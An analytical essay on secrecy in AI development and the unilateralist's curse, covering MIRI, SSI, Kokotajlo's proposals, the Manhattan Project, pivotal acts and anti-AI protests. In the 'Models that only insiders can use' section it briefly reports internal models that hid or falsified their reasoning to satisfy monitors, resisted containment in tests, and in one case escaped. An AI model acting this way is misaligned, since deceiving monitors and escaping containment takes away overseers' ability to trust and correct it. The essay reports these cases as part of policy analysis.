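In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results stayed inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that alignment work might accidentally help people build more powerful AI, and used two comparisons to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment research turned out like that, MIRI could safely publish everything. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. If alignment research turned out like probability theory, publishing it might speed up the technology MIRI feared. MIRI could still release withheld results later, whereas publication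 was irreversible.

Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Soares said that he and his colleagues had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing outside. He doubted that outsiders were missing much, and compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could not state it precisely. In this comparison, most scientists could wait for the equations James Clerk Maxwell later produced.

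Soares expected secrecy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, get criticism and work with outsiders, but he thought the research would still go faster overall. He also conceded that the danger of helping other developers mattered less if AGI was close, because they would need few new ideas from MIRI. His argument for withholding theoretical work is therefore weaker for anyone who accepts current forecasts that AGI is near. It doesn't cover a leading company's training methods, which a rival could use immediately.

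OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, welcomed the experiment because it would show other researchers what such a policy did, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The experiment showed them very little. The new research had largely failed by the end of 2020, though Soares had written in 2018 that nobody on the team expected it "to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he could not tell whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

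This does not prove that secrecy caused the failure, since plenty of published research also fails. But outsiders had little chance to work out which explanation was right, and another group could unknowingly repeat the mistake. MIRI has since turned to public campaigning. Its 2024 strategy update does not mention the nondisclosure policy, so it is unclear how much of the policy is still in force. MIRI could campaign and still keep the policy, because the reasons for withholding technical ideas do not apply to warnings.

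### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. On its website, the company describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and says its business model protects that work from short-term commercial pressure.

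The plan is mainly a way to avoid competition. A laboratory with nothing to sell can take its time because it doesn't have to keep up with rivals' products, a pressure that can force companies into bad trade-offs. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever added that SSI's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because other companies spend much of their money on running and selling products.

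When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in letting the world see powerful AI. He argued that people can read an essay about what AI will do and forget it, but that watching an AI do it is incomparable. He had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and said he expected some gradual release even under the original plan.

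Patel objected that thinking about a technology is rarely the main way engineers make it safe. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Learning from use is less helpful for a failure that kills everyone, but a laboratory that releases nothing misses the smaller failures that might come first.

SSI has had to share unpublished research with Nvidia, a chipmaker that also supplies its competitors. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that SSI had no product or revenue but was worth $32 billion, and that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (Evertiq, 2026) put the investment at $5 billion. A secret laboratory still needs money and chips, and the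 companies that provide them can insist on seeing its research, but the people who would share the consequences of a mistake have no such leverage.

A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that the company might soon show its first product. Releasing a product would expose SSI to some of the market pressure it was set up to avoid, but would also give outsiders something to examine.

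### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made the fullest argument against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He estimated that leading companies typically announced a new AI ability three to nine months after first having it. He expected this delay to grow as AI approached human level, because company leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down, and would need fewer employees as AI did more of the research.

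A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the most powerful AI in the world was aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the company leaders would tell the White House early, even if they had bad motives. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one who already knew and approved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

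He expected such a group to make mistakes it couldn't see. Some alignment failures are visible, and engineers can correct them. In others, the AI tries to stop anyone from noticing or fixing the problem, and a single such failure could be catastrophic once people have given a highly capable system wide access. He compared AI with SpaceX's Starship rocket. Starship's engineers have well-understood laws of physics and detailed simulations, but their test launches still blew up. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will learn.

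More reviewers would help most with faults that are hard to spot. Suppose each reviewer independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. Thirty reviewers would have about a 3% chance of finding it, and a thousand would have about a 63% chance. Real reviewers are less independent than this, since many share the same training and tools, but thirty colleagues who have worked together under the same deadline are probably even less independent than a thousand strangers. A company might also ignore what reviewers find.

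Kokotajlo also argued that even if the AI were perfectly obedient, the insiders would have unprecedented power over everyone else. He had once thought the answer was for good people to build such an AI first, but he now expected the situation to be so chaotic that they too would be tempted to abuse their power.

He had also thought that announcing progress would make rivals speed up and cut corners, but he came to believe that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He expected the Chinese government to learn of any progress through spying, whatever the American public knew. He also decided he had been wrong to treat openness as a single scale from total secrecy to free publication of the weights. The public could know what a system can do, and scientists could study it, without terrorists being able to download it.

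Kokotajlo's proposals follow from that distinction. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their systems reached agreed scores on certain tests, companies would publish the best results of their internal models. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside a company. Each company would also publish a safety case, its argument that it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise that argument without asking permission. He was more confident in his diagnosis than in any of these remedies.

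Openness could still speed up other American companies, even if Beijing learned nothing new from it. These companies probably can't spy on each other as well as a government can. Published results would show them which research directions work and help them persuade investors to pay for more. Access to a model might also let a competitor train a cheaper one on its answers. These are serious drawbacks if the leading company is unusually careful and uses its lead for safety work.

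The safety benefits of secrecy are much smaller if the company would not have spent its lead on safety. Suppose disclosure shortens a company's lead by two months, half of which it would have spent on safety. The company then loses a month of safety work by, say, thirty people, or about 600 working days. Ten thousand outside researchers would match that in half an hour each. An outsider's half-hour is worth less than an insider's, and some research can't be divided up, but outsiders could be far less productive and still make up the loss by working longer. Limiting access and checking how people use it would also reduce what competitors learn. The objection that disclosure helps competitors is much stronger against publishing training methods than against publishing test results and safety arguments.

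### What the Manhattan Project hid

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He says it was hidden from Congress, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. This is broadly right, though some members of Congress did know. The army hid the project's cost, which eventually reached about $2 billion, inside larger military budgets. In 1944 officials told a handful of House and Senate leaders, who got the money approved without a debate. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating wartime waste, dropped his questions about the project's factories in 1943 at the request of the Secretary of War. He received his first full briefing in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

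There was a sound military reason for this secrecy, because if more than 500 legislators had been told, the information might have reached Germany and Japan. But officials also had their own reputations to think about. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser to President Roosevelt, warned him that if the project failed, it would face relentless investigation.

Soviet intelligence learned more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. By that estimate, better protection against theft would have delayed the Soviet bomb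 by two or three years, but keeping the project secret from Congress did nothing to stop Fuchs.

The record on withholding research is mixed. In 1940 American physicists largely stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission. They held back a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists misjudged graphite and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians dispute how much this slowed Germany. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet programme.

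Kokotajlo also recalls that some of the project's physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not. But the American designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists might have missed the error too, but they had no opportunity to catch it.

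The American project began out of fear of a German bomb, and that fear lasted longer than the evidence for one. By 1942 the German army had concluded that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German research was still at an early stage. Few of the scientists at Los Alamos saw this evidence. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of the year after learning that Germany had no bomb programme, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

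By then the government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, so the work would probably have continued anyway. But most of the people working on it could not check whether their original reason for doing so still applied. An AI company's staff would be in the same position if they were racing a foreign rival whose progress only a few officials could see.

### Models that only insiders can use

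The delay that Kokotajlo described is now a public issue. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their released ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described systems that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

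Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but it does not stop the model itself from escaping, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

The companies disclose some information about these models. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI publicised hundreds of mathematical results from a model of its own. But a company can publicise its successes and say less about how hard its models are to control. If it does, it can't fairly treat the government's inaction as proof that institutions are hopeless, because officials can't respond to dangers they don't know about.

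California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal with this directly. Its strictest duties, which apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, fall well short of what Kokotajlo proposed.

| Kokotajlo's proposal | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publish the abilities of internal models | Publish a report when a new model is released |
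| Give 10,000 outside researchers access | No outside access, only a description of any outside evaluators used |
| Publish a safety case and invite comment | Publish a general safety framework, and send state officials summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Let employees criticise the safety case in public | Protect certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers |

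Companies normally send the summaries every three months, and the public has no right to see them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. So the state should learn of some of the worst failures, but mostly from the companies' own assessments. SSI, which had no revenue in July, would not have to report on internal use, however powerful its models became.

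The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing power threshold, though the Act's research exemption may weaken this duty for models that stay inside the company.

Much of what the public knows about the latest internal models therefore comes from employees willing to talk. There may be fewer such sources as AI does more of the work, since a company can monitor an AI system constantly, erase its memory and stop it from contacting anyone outside. Huge data centres would still be visible from the air, but they look much the same whether they are serving customers or training a superintelligence. An employee who raised the alarm would need documents or test results to back it up, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they might dismiss a true one.

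## How far does the unilateralist's curse weaken the case?

People who act alone, openly or in secret, trust their own judgement over that of others who could have acted and chose not to. They are sometimes right, but there is a statistical reason to doubt their judgement even when they are intelligent, unbiased and sincere. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, somebody will take it too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

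### How the curse works

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of scientists working on a vaccine who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, so the others' caution fails to keep it secret.

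Bostrom and colleagues model such cases with *N* actors who all want what is best for everyone. The step they are considering has a true value *V\**, which is positive if it would do more good than harm. Each actor's estimate of this value equals *V\** plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each actor takes the step if their own estimate is above zero.

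Suppose *V\** is negative, so nobody should act. An actor correctly holds back as long as their error is smaller than −*V\**, because only a larger error would lift the estimate above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is below *x*. One actor then holds back with probability *F*(−*V\**), and all *N* hold back with probability *F*(−*V\**)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is

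1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

The table assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm from a step with a value of −1 is about the size of a typical error.

| Number of actors | Chance that somebody acts if *V\** = −1 | Chance if *V\** = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

In the bottom row, each of the ten actors has an 84% chance of judging a −1 step correctly, but at least one will probably misjudge it and cause the harm. The effect is much smaller for the worse step, so the curse matters most where reasonable people could disagree. Having many actors helps when the step is good. If *V\** is +1, a single actor would miss the opportunity 16% of the time, but five would all miss it only about once in 10,000 cases.

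Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest estimate is usually too high, so the winner often overpays even if the average estimate is accurate. The main difference is that a company that overpays loses its own money, while someone who carries out a pivotal act after overestimating its value imposes the consequences on everyone else.

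Good motives don't prevent the curse, because every actor in the model already has them. Overconfidence or a financial stake would make harmful steps even more likely, but the curse would exist without them.

### What should the most optimistic actor do?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in this situation would act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way to follow it is to share information. If five actors average their estimates of a step worth −1, the average has about a 1% chance of being above zero, while the chance that at least one of the five estimates is above zero is 58%. But the actors may not know about each other, and telling others may be the dangerous step, as with the HIV discovery. People also often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

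Actors who cannot talk to each other can still allow for what the others probably think. One actor's choice changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, and in that case everybody else must have judged the step less favourably. Each actor should therefore decide as if their own estimate were the highest, much as a sensible bidder for an oil field offers less than they think it is worth.

In practice, this means acting only when a step's estimated value passes some threshold above zero. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, good and bad steps are equally likely, and the best threshold rises from 0 for one actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. If four actors use a threshold of 1, the chance that one of them takes a step worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. They would still take a step worth +1 about 94% of the time, so the extra caution would seldom prevent a good step. To choose the threshold, though,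 each actor needs a rough idea of how many others could act.

The remaining option is to keep one's own opinion but let somebody else decide. The paper's phrase for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of five actors may decide, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 falls from 58% to 16%. If they decide by majority vote instead, it falls to 3%. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

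If a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if most of the others would probably approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but even a rough guess should restrain somebody who knows they are unusually optimistic.

Actors can also defer to existing law. This is the least attractive remedy for someone who has already decided that institutions are inadequate. It also doesn't work well between countries, because the country that views an action most favorably is the most likely to allow it.

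### Do careful actors escape the curse?

The derivation assumes that each actor follows their own estimate without considering anyone else's. Some people therefore object that the curse affects only naive actors. The objection draws on the theory of jury voting, which the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed in the 1990s.

Suppose three actors each have evidence that is right 75% of the time, and good and bad steps are equally likely. One of them has favourable evidence. If the other two simply follow their own evidence, her choice matters only when both of them have unfavourable evidence. In that case, the chance that the step is good is only 25%, so she should hold back. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody acts. She then can't infer anything about the others' evidence from their inaction, so she has reason to act after all.

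Actors can avoid the curse if each acts on favourable evidence only some of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors cannot communicate, none of them can improve on their best shared strategy by departing from it alone, so well-meaning actors who have found that strategy have no reason to abandon it.

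In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) describe actors who each see a green or red light that is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are fifteen actors, good and bad steps are equally likely, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. The best shared strategy is then for each actor to act on a green light about 15% of the time.

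| How the fifteen decide | A bad step goes ahead | A good step does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own light | 99% | almost never |
| Each acts on a green light 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

So the objection is partly right, since careful actors avoid near-certain harm. But fifteen careful actors who can't coordinate make more mistakes on average than any one of them would alone, and far more than they would if they voted.

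Most people also find this kind of reasoning difficult. In a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, buyers made offers for an object whose value only the seller knew. A low offer would succeed only if the object was worth little, so buyers should have bid cautiously. In one version of the experiment, they bid 3.78 on average when the best bid was about 3.00, according to figures in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026).

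Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, tested the reasoning more directly. Each participant voted with two computers on whether a hidden ball was red or blue, and won $2 if the majority was right. The computers knew the colour, and in most rounds they voted red whenever the ball was red, so they could disagree only if it was blue. The participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, so blue was the right vote in those rounds. In the other rounds the colours were reversed, and red was the right vote. Without feedback, 79% of participants failed to work this out, and half still failed with detailed feedback after each round.

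When a new group could see the computers' votes first, only 22% got it wrong. Esponda and Vespa then asked those who had succeeded to vote without seeing the computers' votes, and 79% failed. People seem to learn much more from choices they can see than from choices they have to imagine. An AI company gets useful evidence from knowing that a rival had a dangerous ability and declined to use it, but a rival that keeps its abilities secret also hides its decisions not to use them.

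### Who should get a vote?

A vote lifts the curse only if the right people take part, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open who those people are. The vote could be limited to those capable of taking the step, who are often easy to identify. But this can give a strange result, because two of three capable actors could approve a step that would affect millions of people, nearly all of whom think it harmful.

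Letting the three decide is open to a moral objection, since the people affected may have a right to a say. The three votes are also a biased sample of informed opinion, because some people who could have become capable of taking the step didn't, having decided early on that it was a bad idea. This bias is a serious problem for AI, since a vote among the heads of the leading AI companies would include almost nobody who thinks such companies should not exist.

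However, outsiders may know less, and sometimes nobody can inform them without doing the thing in dispute. For example, telling the public how to make HIV spread through the air, so that they could vote on publishing the method, would itself publish it. The 2013 version suggests that insiders could instead imagine how the public would vote if it knew the facts. AI companies have less need to do this because they can disclose what a system does without releasing it.

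There is also a case for excluding some capable actors from the vote. If five countries could each cool the planet and four agree to accept the result, it seems unfair to count the vote of a fifth that will go ahead regardless. Excluding it might also give it a reason to accept the result. But an excluded country would still have the technology, so the other four would have to find a way to restrain it.

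### Does the curse apply to founding an AI company?

Founding an AI company differs from the model in two ways. In the model, it doesn't matter who takes the step, and a second actor taking it changes nothing. Founders usually argue that it matters a great deal who builds AI, and each new company adds another competitor. The curse therefore affects the number of AI companies as well as whether any exist.

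Suppose that twenty groups could each start a leading AI company and that every new company would have a value of −1. If each group has a 16% chance of misjudging its own case, about three companies will start, all led by people who sincerely believe that theirs is the exception. A founder who counts only existing rivals will overlook the other seventeen groups, which decided not to build.

The founders' errors are probably not independent, because many of the founders have worked together, read the same arguments and raised money from the same investors. The next table shows how much this matters for five actors and a step worth −1.

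| How much of the variation in errors the actors share | Somebody wrongly acts | Their average estimate is wrongly positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1% |
| Half | 41% | 10% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because five people who think alike are in effect fewer than five separate judges. They also weaken the remedy of consulting others. A founder who consults four former colleagues gets much less protection than one who consults four equally well-informed strangers, but might feel just as reassured.

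A founder can change the company's policies or close it if it seems to be doing harm. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can undo an action. But closing the company might not slow the rivals it had provoked into moving faster.

### Does it apply to a pivotal act?

For a pivotal act, *N* is the number of groups that become able to attempt one before the danger passes. Yudkowsky expected about five other developers to reach a dangerous level of ability within two years of the first. If the act would have a value of −1, the chance that at least one of the six wrongly attempts it is about 65%. A group that holds back cannot prevent the next group from going ahead. It might also change its own mind later, so the same group may have several chances to make the mistake.

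If an act is irreversible, one mistaken decision to act outweighs any number of correct decisions to wait, because nobody else can point out the flaw and undo it. But someone who expects extinction can answer that waiting is also irreversible. In the model, *V\** is the value of acting compared with what would happen if nobody acted. If everyone would otherwise die, even a risky attempt may have a positive value, and then it is good to have several groups willing to try.

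This is a strong reply if the pessimism behind it is justified. The thresholds given earlier assume that good and bad steps are equally likely. If two actors initially believe such a step is worth +1 on average, their best threshold falls from 0.54 to about −0.1, so they should go ahead even when their own evidence is neutral.

However, pessimism about institutions is an estimate that can be wrong, and it varies from person to person. Suppose a hundred well-informed people put the chance that institutions will cope at anywhere from 5% to 80%. Those who decide to act alone will mostly come from the bottom of that range, for the same reason that the winner of an auction is usually one of the bidders with the highest estimates. They should therefore apply the principle of conformity to their low estimate as well as to the details of the plan, and ask why people who have seen much the same evidence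 are more hopeful.

The unilateralist's curse also strengthens the argument that AI may soon be catastrophic. If any one of several AI companies can build superintelligence, the company most confident that it is safe is likely to build it first, even if the others think it far too dangerous. AI companies already make that decision without the consent of the people at risk. A group planning a pivotal act could fairly say that somebody's optimism will decide the matter whether or not it acts. But the group's own act would still depend on the judgement of whoever was most optimistic about rescuing the world. A treaty or law that took the decision away from individual companies and groups would deal with both problems.

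### What about the mavericks who were right?

Bostrom and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and it isn't clear that history would have gone better if the dissidents had conformed. In 1971, for example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking the papers would be wrong, so if he had decided by imagining a vote among those colleagues, he would have kept quiet. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also admit it is embarrassing that, under their principle, Galileo apparently should have obeyed the Catholic Church.

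"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several explanations for why unilateral action seems to have turned out well in the past. People may remember the unilateral acts that succeeded and forget the rest. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Ellsberg's decision to leak the Pentagon Papers might have won a hypothetical vote that included the public. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse helped offset a lack of independent thinking. Finally, mavericks may have been lucky, since centuries of bold research might amount to a single large bet on science that happened to succeed.

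One critic of the principle thinks that excessive conformity is still the more common fault. Dissenters risk their jobs, their friendships and sometimes their freedom. Finding a better way of doing something is already hard, and a rule against trying would make it harder. The critic argues that people who want to prevent a particular action should show what harm it would do, and that in most fields independence does much more good than harm.

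That is persuasive for a scientist with an unpopular theory, but less so for the founder of an AI company, who may have investors offering billions of dollars. The law and the fear of retaliation, among other things, strongly discourage people from attempting a pivotal act. The curse may therefore increase the number of AI companies more than the number of attempted pivotal acts, though a mistaken pivotal act could do far more damage.

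The mavericks' actions also differ from a pivotal act because they left other people able to judge and respond. Other astronomers could check Galileo's claims. Ellsberg gave the public information and left it to decide what to do about the war, which gave more people a say. A group that used AI to shut down every rival would be the only one left with a say.

Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 is a closer comparison. He realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and took the idea to colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's bomb project, although historians usually give more weight to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could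 not undo the disclosure.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs can likewise pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since society gains from the few that succeed. Armstrong expects the curse to do real damage where disasters are rare but extreme, regulation is weak, or a technology is new. He gives future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

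AI is better regulated than it used to be, but it does not yet have an equivalent of drug trials, in which someone other than the developer must be satisfied before the work continues. Past mavericks mostly succeeded in fields where other people could catch their mistakes, so their successes are weak evidence about an act that would leave nobody able to catch a mistake.

### Does the keenest actor really get their way?

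Economists have used games about solar geoengineering to test a related problem. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere, and it may be cheap enough for one country to do alone. The country that wants the most cooling could then impose its preference on everyone, which economists call free-driving.

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues had 144 students in Bologna play a game in teams of two. In the main part, each group had six teams, and each team chose how much to add to a shared total. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each unit cost the team that added it 4 tokens, and every team lost 10 tokens for each unit between the total and its ideal. The teams that wanted 10 therefore had reason to keep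 adding until the total reached 10, although 6 was best for the group.

The average total was 9.8, and groups earned 82% of the maximum. In a second version, teams could also undo one another's contributions. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the ideal of 6, but groups earned only 34% of the maximum. Teams wasted money cancelling one another's contributions, and the total varied so much that it was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds.

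Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the test with 192 students in Wyoming, who played in groups of three with new partners each round. The average total was 10.01, again far above the best total of 6. The player who wanted the most supplied 64% of it, whereas theory predicted they would supply all of it. When only the largest contribution counted, which is closer to a pivotal act, the average fell only slightly, to 9.48.

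These games support the claim that one determined actor can set the outcome for everybody. They do not test the curse itself, because the players knew exactly what each outcome was worth and wanted different things. In the model of the curse, people want the same thing but misjudge how to get it. Disputes over AI involve both conflicting goals and errors of judgment. American and Chinese officials may disagree about the risk of losing control of an AI, and they would still disagree about who should lead even if they had all the same facts.

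Sharing information can correct errors but does not remove a conflict of interest. A follow-up experiment by Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let players pay each other to hold back. The payments helped only a little, although in theory they should have solved the problem. Players did better when they negotiated within a structured framework than when they made separate deals in pairs. For governments, this favours a common set of rules over private bargains.

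### When one holdout can block everyone

The reverse of the curse is the spoiler case, in which any one actor can block a step. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the dead god Baldr may return to life if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays dead. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can similarly veto a resolution.

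The same mathematics applies when any one party can block a good action. Suppose a treaty on AI would be beneficial, but ten governments must all accept it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is 82%, even though all of them are sincere and usually right. Anyone who argues that institutions will not act in time can cite this result, and real governments also have selfish reasons to refuse.

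The argument's strength depends on how many governments must agree. If only the United States and China had to agree, the chance of a mistaken refusal would be 29%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect after ratification by only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states.

A treaty that everyone has signed can still fail. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that agreements between states nearly always need every party's signature to begin, but let any party leave on its own. The United States, for example, has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice, and the agreement has continued without it. A halt to advanced AI might not survive a leading developer's departure as easily, because the others would fear falling behind.

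The right to block a decision protects people from bad ones. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) compared mock juries that had to be unanimous with juries that decided by majority. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicted that unanimity could lead to more wrongful convictions, because jurors would reason that their vote mattered only if everyone else already favoured conviction. In the experiment, however, unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants. A government may therefore have a better reason than obstruction for insisting on a veto over AI policy.

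The principle of conformity also applies to potential spoilers. A government about to block a treaty that every other government supports should consider whether it has misjudged the treaty, just as a group about to act alone should consider why nobody else has. The next table applies three rules to five actors who each judge correctly 84% of the time.

| Rule | A step worth −1 goes ahead | A step worth +1 does not |
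|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can go ahead | 58% | about 0.01% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone must agree | about 0.01% | 58% |

Someone who rejects unanimity because it blocks good treaties has no reason to prefer unilateral action, which lets bad steps through just as often. On these numbers, an agreement works better if most of the capable states can bring it into force without waiting for the last one. The main difficulty is a state that stays outside, since it can still build the technology alone if it has enough chips and skilled people.

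## Does the argument justify drastic protest, sabotage or violence?

If the argument for acting alone is sound, it might also justify drastic action by people who have no powerful AI. Few people could attempt a pivotal act or found a leading AI company, but almost anyone can block a door or start a fire. Whether the argument justifies an action depends a lot on how far that action overrides other people. A hunger striker risks only their own body, while a blockade keeps others out of a building for a few hours, sabotage destroys their property, and violence may kill them.

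### Hunger strikes and blockades

On September 1, 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted the company to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to end the AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. In *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race.

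Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told the local news site Gazetteer SF. Amodei had not replied.

Trazzi then turned to organising marches. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted dozens of people at one in March 2026. The writer Robin Sloan joined another in July because he admired its demand that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if every other major company credibly does the same (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). The usual excuse for not pausing is that a company which pauses alone only loses its place, but this promise binds no company until all its rivals have stopped too. Amodei and other chief executives spoke in favour of slowing down that September, but there is no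 evidence that the strikers or marchers persuaded them.

In 2024, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban. Both had belonged to PauseAI, a larger campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who runs its American sister organisation, says "I kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). On February 22, 2025, Stop AI's members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. It was a Saturday, and the offices were closed (KQED, *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*). Police invited them to carry on protesting from the public sidewalk a few feet away (San Francisco District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*). They refused, and the police cited them and cut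 the chains.

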